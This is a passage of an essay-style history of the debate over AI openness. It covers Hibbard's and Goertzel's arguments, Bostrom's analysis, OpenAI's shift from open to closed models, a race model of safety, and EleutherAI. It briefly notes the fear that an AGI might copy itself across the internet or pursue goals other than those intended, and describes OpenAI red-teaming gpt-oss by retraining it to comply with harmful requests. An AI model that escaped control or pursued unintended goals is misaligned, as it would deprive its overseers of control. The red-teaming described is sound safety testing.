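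| The code and the trained model | Gains little directly, though somebody may offer a version without the nudging | Can run any test, and can look inside the model for the nudging | Gets a working persuasion system to use in another election |

The citizen benefits mostly from the first disclosure and the hostile group mostly from the last, so Krakovna was right that the petition would have been safer, and probably easier to sign, if it had asked only for transparency. The difficulty is that the researcher learns something from every disclosure but the most from the last, which also helps the hostile group.

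The company could also lie about who pays it. Hibbard's defence treats open source as part of transparency for this reason, citing the Volkswagen emissions software as an example. That is a fair reply to Krakovna, but it shows only that somebody independent has to check the company's statements, not that everyone needs a copy of the source code. Hibbard did not discuss dividing the petition in two.

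Krakovna set out her own position that August in *Clopen AI* (2016). She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both bad, and that companies should decide separately about each kind of information. They should be open about strategy, such as their goals, forecasts and ethics board members. She considered papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it and the AGI might copy itself across the internet.

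She also proposed that a company could publish the *objective function*, the formula that scores how well the system is doing, and withhold the optimization code, which finds ways to raise the score. The public could then see what the AI was designed to achieve without being able to build it. This works less well for a modern chatbot, because part of the formula is often another trained model, which has learned from people's ratings of answers. Nobody can tell what that model rewards by reading it, and a rival could use it to train its own chatbot. A system can also learn to pursue something other than what the formula was meant to reward. And as Krakovna noted, it is hard to verify how much a company is sharing.

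Nick Bostrom came to similar conclusions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought openness about goals and safety methods was probably good, but that openness about code and science could make the race to build advanced AI closer. If making an AI safe takes six months after everything else works, a developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals have the same code has to skip it or give up the lead. Writing in a law journal, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that calling AI "open" or "closed" is a dangerous oversimplification inherited from software, because different people control AI's components, from computing power to labour.

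### Alexander's argument and its premises

Hibbard addressed his defence mainly to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had published *Should AI Be Open?* in December 2015 in response to the founding of OpenAI. In that essay, Dr. Good publishes his findings, and Dr. Amoral downloads them and builds a superintelligence first. The essay begins with another parable, in which some well-meaning people in 1920 fear that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send the instructions to every household. A mistake in building the bomb usually destroys a hemisphere, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

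His argument depends on five premises:

1. AI will go from well below human ability to far above it very quickly (a hard takeoff).
2. Powerful AI is hard to control, so a careful builder needs extra time to make it safe.
3. At least one builder will not take that time.
4. That builder can turn the published findings into a working AI.
5. It would be much worse for AI to kill everyone than for one company or government to control it.

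If takeoff is slow, the case for secrecy is much weaker. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense in a world with many roughly equal AIs that people could adjust over time. But he paired slow progress with easy control, and said little about slow progress with difficult control. If progress is slow and control is difficult, careless builders would still cause accidents, but the early accidents would involve weaker systems, and outsiders could study what went wrong. So far, AI has come closest to this combination. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows Epoch's index of the best models' abilities rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is fast but gives people time to react, and developers still can't reliably control their models.

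Alexander's main evidence for a hard takeoff was that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and then only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. However, human brains changed little between spears and nuclear weapons. People mostly accumulated knowledge, which suggests that great ability can take a long time to build up even after the brain is in place.

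If AI is easy to control but there is still a hard takeoff, Alexander's conclusion holds for a different reason. Whoever has the first powerful AI could use it to overpower the government, so it would be foolish to give the research to a malicious person, whom he called Dr. Evil. Hibbard's fear of a secret monopoly is also most reasonable in this case, because the monopolist's AI would do what its owner wanted.

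Without the third premise, publication would be safe even after a hard takeoff, provided that nobody was malicious either. But with many builders, it is hard to believe that all of them will be careful. The fourth premise is more doubtful, because a powerful AI may not be as cheap to build as a bomb made from car parts. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, in an email that Willison (2024) quotes, relied on most of the same premises but specified that the unscrupulous builder would have an overwhelming amount of hardware.

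The last premise is a judgement about values. Someone who considers permanent rule by a small group almost as bad as extinction can reasonably accept some extra risk of an accident to avoid it. Alexander would have preferred constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought the difference was small compared with the destruction of humanity. He also expected governments to break up or regulate a company that became too powerful. Hibbard replied that AI's complexity made it an ideal candidate for *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. He thought only an informed public could prevent that.

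### The replies of March 2016

Hibbard attacked both the first and fourth premises by claiming that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions could afford. He argued that the winner of the race would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, so neither its hardware nor its efficiency was likely to grow explosively afterwards. He also borrowed an argument from Matt Mahoney, a regular on the AGI list, that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing, and that an AI can acquire knowledge only as fast as it can interact with the world.

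His last argument against a fast takeoff came from biology. Among mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 10,000, signals pass through about the same number of connections, roughly 2.6, to get from one part of the network to another. Larger brains do this with more connections per neuron, so Hibbard expected each increase in the size of an AI to become more expensive. This is weak evidence, since engineers don't have to copy how mammal brains are wired. Even if growth did become more expensive, a rich enough company could pay for it.

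Hibbard thought that even slow progress would lead to a few large AIs, rather than the many equal AIs Alexander described. An early AI would earn money for its owner, who would buy more intelligence and pull further ahead. The few large AIs would then shape everyone's lives, and he most feared that they would manipulate people through ordinary conversation. His remedy was overwhelming public opinion, which would lead the best developers to refuse to work on secret projects and governments to find and stop the rest.

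Publishing the code, as Hibbard wanted, could help the rich organizations he distrusted, unless the public had some way to control what they did with it. Bostrom pointed out that if everybody has the same algorithms, the main remaining advantages are computing power and data, and computing power depends largely on existing wealth.

Goertzel replied on 20 March in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben. Some readers had complained that large companies would buy any small group that made progress. He answered that some people could not be bought, either because they were already rich, like OpenAI's backers, or because they were "crazy / idealistic", like OpenCog's developers. If they got far enough, they could start an open movement that outgrew the companies, as Linux had in some respects. (OpenAI turned out to need far more money than its founders had given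 it.)

Goertzel conceded to readers worried about bad actors that a given AGI might well be safer in the hands of a trustworthy group. But he thought openness would change which AGI got built, because a large, varied community with no product to sell would notice risks that a company overlooked and build a more robust and beneficial AGI. He admitted that this depended on AGI being a complicated system with many parts. If it turned out to be one simple trick, he saw a reasonable case for keeping the trick secret. He also expected a complicated design to leak anyway, because company employees change jobs.

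Goertzel suggested using a decision tree, which he did not draw, to compare the chances of things going wrong with a malicious group, a well-meaning group, and a group with narrow commercial or military aims. Suppose, using invented figures, that those chances are 1%, 4% and 15% if AGI is closed, and 10%, 3% and 5% if it is open. The totals are 20% and 18%, so openness is slightly safer even though it makes malicious use ten times as likely. If the chance of malicious use with open AGI were 13% instead of 10%, closed AGI would be safer. Goertzel was right that the risk of misuse doesn't settle the question by itself, but his own argument doesn't settle it either, and he said he had no "simple, knockout argument".

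The two defences also conflict. If Hibbard was right that only a few institutions could afford human-level AI, a movement of idealists would struggle to build it before the companies did. But if such a movement could succeed, as Goertzel claimed, a well-organized hostile group might be able to afford it too. A government or large donor could pay for the idealists' computers, but the movement would then depend on one of the powerful institutions it was meant to outgrow.

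### Hibbard and the Asilomar principles

In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute published 23 principles for AI from a conference at Asilomar, California. Hibbard refused to sign them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he objected that the only two principles about transparency covered explanations of harm and of judicial decisions. Other principles called for AI to respect human values, but he argued that people disagree about values, so without wider transparency the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle the conflicts. He noted that he, Goertzel and Hanson had not been invited to the conference to argue for a stronger principle.

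By then he took misuse more seriously. In a comment on a White House report the previous November, Hibbard (2016) had called "valid" the objection that transparency would tell bad people how to build evil AI, and said that governments must also search for powerful AI systems as they search for weapons. In his reply to the Asilomar principles, he wrote that investigators could look for heavy use of processors, electricity and network capacity, and for the interactions an AI needs in order to learn. He quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that data was the "defensible barrier, not algorithms", and that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. Hibbard concluded that publishing algorithms would not help bad people much.

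### What it costs to train and run a strong model

Hibbard's claim about resources has held up well for training the most advanced models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most computing-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the factor at 3.5. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run cost less than $1 million a decade ago and now costs hundreds of millions, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest ones use nearly a gigawatt of electricity, which nobody could hide from a government that was looking.

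But he was wrong to expect growth to slow because the leaders were already using their computers well. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls over time. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a training run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $20 million in four years and $2 million in ten, even without better methods. Epoch AI projects that by 2030, tens or hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fixed computing threshold, like the one Hibbard suggested in 2016, would therefore cover more and more projects, while the smallest dangerous amount of computing might become affordable to groups too small for anyone to notice.

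Published research may lower the barrier further. Epoch AI compared three AI companies and found that final training runs used only a minority of each company's research and development computing. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and a newcomer could skip some of these by reading about other people's results. The figures for the Chinese company MiniMax fit this idea, but those for another, Z.ai, do not.

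Once a developer releases a trained model, other people can run it without paying to develop it. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models.

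Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026), so even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. A hostile group could rent enough servers, although the company renting them out might notice. Smaller models don't require rented servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier, though developers may have tuned such models to do well on tests.

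The argument from resources supports publishing designs and training methods far better than it supports publishing trained models. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't need a data centre or the training data, and can run a small model at home without using noticeably more electricity than someone playing a video game.

Hibbard later looked for other ways to enforce openness. In *We Need AI Transparency* (2019), he allowed that national security might require an exception, though never for a system that interacts with the public, and he wanted experts to examine known systems. *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023) proposed denying internet access to any AI that communicated with the public unless it was completely transparent. Its owners would have to publish its source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions they gave it. He rejected confidential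 audits because a small group of auditors could be captured too. The New York Times and The Guardian turned the article down.

His list includes the information the citizen in the example would most want, but it does not mention trained weights. If owners could withhold the weights, a hostile group would still have to pay for its own training, but so would a researcher who wanted to confirm that the published code had produced the system people were using. The threat of losing internet access would also work best on companies that need customers, while a group running a downloaded model behind fake human accounts would not declare it.

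## OpenAI's promise of openness and its retreat

OpenAI began with far more funding than any open project Hibbard or Goertzel had worked on. Its founders announced it in December 2015, three months before the petition, as a nonprofit research company that would share its work. By 2023 it was selling access to its best model and would not disclose the model's size. The founders had expected to become less open for the sake of safety. Competition later became the main reason given, though the founders had not mentioned it at the time.

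### What the founders promised

In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Encouraging researchers to publish did not commit OpenAI to releasing every model.

On another early web page, OpenAI also promised that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", though in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. In its early tax filings, OpenAI stated that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Willison compared the filings and found that OpenAI had dropped this sentence in 2018.

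OpenAI publicly argued that openness would prevent a concentration of power. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, as saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have "AI superpower".

The founders were more cautious in private. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, many of which became public through a later lawsuit. In June 2015 Altman proposed that the founders keep discussing which work to open-source and which to withhold. In November he planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

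Openness was also a recruiting tool for OpenAI, which was competing with Google's DeepMind and others for a small number of researchers. It was offering new staff a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, while one person it wanted was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote of the announcement that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

### Sutskever's email

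On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email warning him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*. The copy of the email published by Internal Tech Emails carries the signature of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within an hour.

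Sutskever accepted the essay's argument for a hard takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

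Sutskever wanted OpenAI to close later for safety and to stay open in the meantime because openness helped with hiring. He did not mention the benefit Hibbard and Goertzel cared about most, that outsiders might find mistakes in OpenAI's work. When OpenAI (2024) published part of the email to defend itself against Musk, it ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, which appears in the longer extract on Willison's blog. The omitted remark suggests that OpenAI benefited from looking more permanently open than its founders meant it to be.

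The founders partly disclosed the plan. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drafted answers for a fact checker at Wired. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He said OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits". He also argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check.

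### Bostrom on early and late openness

Bostrom's 2017 paper, which uses OpenAI as an example, explains why a developer might want to be open at first and closed later. He argued that publishing is mostly good in the short run. Once a program is written, others can use it at almost no extra cost, so sharing it spreads the benefits quickly. A company that can't profit from its ideas may spend less on finding new ones, but some incentives remain. It can give away software and sell services around it. Openness also attracts researchers, who like to publish because it builds their reputations. Sutskever made this recruitment argument, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't depend on altruism.

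Bostrom grouped the long-run effects under two problems. The *control problem* is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder because it leaves the leading developer less room for caution. A developer with close rivals has no time to finish its safety work and can't take precautions that make its AI less capable without falling behind. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose the safe one. Multiple AIs could restrain one another, but those built from the same published code may share the same flaw.

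Openness helps with control mainly by allowing outside review. Bostrom thought review might improve safety more than performance, because a team that overestimates its AI's abilities soon finds out when the AI fails, but may get no such warning if it overestimates the AI's safety. This is a better version of the many-eyes argument than Goertzel's because it explains why review would do more than speed up progress in general.

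On the political problem, openness makes one developer less likely to keep all the benefits. It helps the rich if computing power is the scarce resource, but small groups if ideas are. Suppose building an AI takes four new ideas, and a small team has a 10% chance of finding each one while a larger team has a 50% chance. If both work in secret, the larger team is 625 times as likely to find all four. If other people have already published three, it is only five times as likely to find the last.

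Bostrom's assessment also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today may accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations should worry more about losing the margin for caution.

Early openness has fewer downsides than late openness, because most of what developers publish years before advanced AI would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing control. This is a serious problem for OpenAI's early position, because Brockman's idea that many agents of similar ability could restrain a bad actor could work only if OpenAI was still sharing when its AI became powerful. Sutskever proposed to stop before then. OpenAI was offering to share the benefits instead, and the public had to trust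 it to do so.

### The charter and GPT-2

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, while sharing research on safety and policy would become more important. It did not mention commercial reasons for secrecy, although it expected to need substantial resources.

The first test of OpenAI's promise came in February 2019, when it described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. It released only a small version with about 124 million parameters. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It cited the charter and called the decision an experiment.

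It then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Between releases, its staff and outside partners looked for misuse. Solaiman and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported what they found:

- They saw people discussing misuse on public forums, but no direct evidence that anyone had misused the model. The people discussing it mostly seemed to lack the skills to do much.
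- Readers rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size and 6.07 for a version about a quarter of its size.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute were able to retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.
- A detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which they did not think was accurate enough to rely on by itself.

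This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence. A skilled propagandist would have no reason to announce the work on a public forum. Waiting also meant nobody could learn how people would have misused the full model if OpenAI had released it in February. However, the two largest versions differed little, which was a good reason to think the last release would add little risk.

Withholding the model delayed replication only briefly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version that month and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

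OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary during the staged release of GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Critics suspected that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's danger for publicity. OpenAI's safety concern was probably sincere, even if the company misjudged the danger. It would hardly have released the whole model nine months after announcing it if it had wanted to keep GPT-2 as a commercial secret.

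### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the return to open weights

OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. In July 2017, Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders had announced $1 billion in pledges, but OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published this history while Musk was suing it, but the emails support its claim that it needed billions. Musk himself wrote in December 2018 that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it".

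Needing money makes secrecy attractive, though not necessary, because investors want a return and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download and run. Novamente had the same problem in the 2000s on a much smaller scale.

In June 2020 OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, a much larger language model, through an online service. It had published the model's size, its sources of training data and much about its methods, but it kept the weights. OpenAI said that sales would pay for research, that few organizations could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. The ability to cut off customers is a safety advantage, since nobody can take back weights once people have downloaded them. But keeping the weights also suits a business that charges for access, so the decision does not show whether safety or revenue mattered more.

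When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld much of the science too. Its technical report gave the model's scores on many tests, including the bar exam, and described some of its risks. But the company declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

The next day, Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge that, of the two reasons, safety was not yet as important as competition, though he expected that to change. He said that many companies wanted to do the same thing, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. Seven years earlier, he had proposed that OpenAI become less open for safety reasons, and OpenAI had promised not to keep information private for private benefit. Hiding methods from competitors is hard to reconcile with that promise unless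 one accepts that OpenAI's own success benefits everyone.

OpenAI partly reversed course after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law article, quotes Altman as suggesting that OpenAI's closed approach may have put it "on the wrong side of history". OpenAI had openly released other models, such as the speech recognizer Whisper, but no language model since GPT-2. On 5 August 2025 it released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allows commercial use. The larger fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller runs on a computer with 16. OpenAI did not release the training data.

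Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could by retraining it to comply with harmful requests and to perform well at biology and hacking tasks (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

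This was a much better test than the 2019 forum monitoring, because the researchers imitated an attacker instead of waiting for one. Part of it measured marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing open models, so OpenAI can justify releasing more capable open models as other companies do. The approach resembles ash's proposal to release a model only after someone else has a similar one.

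| Decision | Safety reasons | Commercial or practical reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Publish most work, 2015–18 | Many people with AI can restrain a bad actor | Helps to recruit researchers |
| Release GPT-2 in stages, 2019 | Time to study deceptive and abusive uses | None given |
| Sell access to GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI can cut off abusive customers | Pays for research; few organizations could run the model |
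| Withhold GPT-4's methods, 2023 | Unspecified "safety implications" | Rivals wanted to build the same thing |
| Release gpt-oss, 2025 | Tests found little added danger | Reaches developers who want to run and modify their own models |

### A model of the race

OpenAI's two reasons for withholding GPT-4's methods are connected, because a company with close competitors may cut back on safety to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

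A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Now suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the rival doesn't try to overtake, the leader wins, and the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the rival on average.
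2. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, which is worth almost *s* − Δ.
3. The rival therefore undercuts the leader if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.
4. So the leader can afford at most *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can justify a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity is 1, the leader can justify only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The threat of being overtaken is enough to create this risk, even if the rival never overtakes the leader.

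Sharing *methods* changes the size of the lead. If the leader publishes its methods and its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.1, then with enmity of 0.5 it can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 instead of 0.4. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to build trust. If sharing also halved enmity, to 0.25, the leader could again maintain a safety level of 0.4. Sharing methods therefore helps in this model only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

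Sharing *safety* methods, by contrast, can let the leader take more precautions. Suppose published research halved how much precautions slow development. The rival would have to give up twice as much safety to make up the same deficit. With enmity again at 0.5, a leader that was 0.2 ahead could therefore choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. This supports Bostrom's view that developers should share safety techniques even if they keep other methods secret.

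Sharing the *benefits* could reduce enmity without giving up any of the lead. This makes Sutskever's distinction between the fruits and the science more attractive than it first appears, if rivals believe the promise. OpenAI's charter also commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would remove one competitor, but OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified. Its rivals do not seem to have been reassured. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

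Sharing *capability levels* means telling others how well a team is doing without telling them how to do better. Armstrong and colleagues found that this usually makes a race more dangerous, which is surprising because a leader that knows it is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead. They compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to a few examples. Teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and μ, so a higher μ makes skill more important and cutting corners less so.

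| Teams | μ | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows | If each knows its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing chooses its safety level for an average situation. If it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to gamble, and if the leader learns that its rival is close behind, it has to gamble too. Some teams learn that they have room to be more careful, but safety can't rise above 1, so in these examples the gains don't make up for the losses. More knowledge isn't always worse, though. In the second row, where skill matters little and enmity is low, telling every team everything is safer than letting each know only its own capability.

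OpenAI withheld GPT-4's methods, which in terms of the race model protected its lead, but published the test scores, which showed competitors how large that lead was. It could hardly have hidden the scores, because anyone who pays for a model can test it. But a company can keep its unreleased models secret, and they are a better guide to who is ahead.

The race model includes only the competing teams, so it doesn't show that companies should hide their progress from everyone. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader proposed adding a government regulator. If a regulator forbade any safety level below 0.7, a rival 0.2 behind could overtake only a leader whose safety was above 0.9. The leader could then choose 0.9 without being overtaken, even with enmity of 1. But to enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know what the teams are doing. Information that makes a race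 more dangerous when only competitors have it could therefore make the race safer if a regulator has it too. Bostrom thought that openness about capabilities would help society prepare, and treated the danger in the race model as one consideration against it.

Another reader pointed out that an AI may need to be safe to work well. A company whose product ignores instructions will lose customers, so some precautions could increase its score. The model also omits outsiders who find mistakes, which is the main benefit claimed for openness, and people who steal or misuse the finished AI. It assumes that the first AI decides everything, that all teams feel the same enmity, and that they know how much risk they are taking. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged several of these simplifications. The model's percentages are not forecasts, but it is useful for showing which way the pressures push.

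### Musk's lawsuit and the policy of 2026

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and sued the company in February 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI responded that he had understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It cited his reply of "Yup" to a 2016 email from Ilya Sutskever, which said that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk dropped the case in June 2024 and filed another in federal court in August.

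After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. The jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The advisory jury was unanimous, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

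Musk and OpenAI had disagreed about when the alleged breach took place. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Such a dispute is likely when a retreat is gradual. OpenAI dropped a sentence from its tax filing in one year, withheld some weights in another and withheld its methods later still, so it is hard to say when a supporter should have sued. Because the jury ruled only on the filing deadline, the verdict left open whether OpenAI's early statements about sharing had ever bound it.

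OpenAI still describes its purpose in much the same terms as in 2015. In April 2026, Altman (2026) warned in *Our principles* that a small group could end up holding power over the future. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) listed resisting the concentration of power as the first of its five principles. But it now tries to spread AI mainly by letting people use its services. Customers get much of the benefit that Musk described in 2015, but only OpenAI can change the terms or withdraw a model.

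According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, Altman considers the worries about releasing GPT-2's weights overblown in hindsight, but says they led to *iterative deployment*, in which OpenAI releases successive models and learns from how people use them. His final principle is adaptability, under which OpenAI reserves the right to change course. He suggested that it might one day have to give up some of its users' freedom to make society more resilient. This is more candid than OpenAI's language in 2015, but because the company can change course, its current policy on openness is no more binding than the last one.

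In late 2026 OpenAI still keeps the weights of its most capable models private. It has begun to let outside assessors examine some of its work without making that work public. Iterative deployment gives outsiders little chance to catch mistakes in models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. For those models, the public depends on the company's own checks and on what the assessors can see.

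## EleutherAI and the record of open-weight models

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a group of volunteers called EleutherAI set out to build a similar model and give it away. Stella Biderman, who later became its director, told the US Senate that the founders thought withholding such models was stifling research into their limits and biases. Over two years the group released three models, each the largest open-source language model when it came out. Companies have since released far stronger ones, so there is now some evidence of what people do with a capable model once they have a copy.

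### A laboratory on a chat server

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Like the people on SL4, they assumed that AGI was coming. One visitor said they would discuss a good test result and then chat as happily about how AGI was going to take the Earth apart.

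*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a server that anyone could join, with all but a few administrative channels open to everyone. There was no formal membership. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers and asked for a share of the group's computing power. Newcomers could search years of old messages, so the server kept a record much as the mailing lists had. Members also felt comfortable posting guesses and failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish.

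EleutherAI's openness let other groups take ideas from its channels and publish them without credit, which Phang and colleagues decided to accept. Relying on volunteers was a bigger problem, because they lost interest or delivered late. In the spring of 2022 so many leaders left for paid jobs that the remaining members wondered if the group was finished. EleutherAI later explained that it had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. It became a nonprofit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff.

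EleutherAI's volunteers could not have afforded the computing needed to train a model of GPT-3's size. Leahy had free access to Google's AI chips through a research programme, but according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, the team concluded that training on these would take more than two years. Then CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers, offered its own chips free of charge. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

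| Release | Date | Parameters in the largest model | Who supplied the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave |
| Pythia | December 2022 | 12 billion | Stability AI and CoreWeave |

CoreWeave's offer neatly answered the free-riding problem that had troubled Novamente. A company that rents out computers can gain when models are free, because people need somewhere to run them. CoreWeave also wanted to break what it saw as Microsoft's monopoly. But under the deal, EleutherAI promised to publish the weights, and it made that promise before it had a model to test. It had already planned to publish them, but if it had changed its mind after seeing the finished model, it would have had to break its promise to its main sponsor.

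### Why they published

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three reasons for releasing one. The first is that safety researchers need the model itself to study how it works inside, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size were safe enough to study before more dangerous ones arrived.

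The second argument is that little remained to be kept secret. EleutherAI thought that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed that simply making a model bigger worked. Any well-funded group could now do the same. The third argument is that withholding language models would not fix society's vulnerability to false information, just as banning Photoshop would not have fixed its vulnerability to faked pictures.

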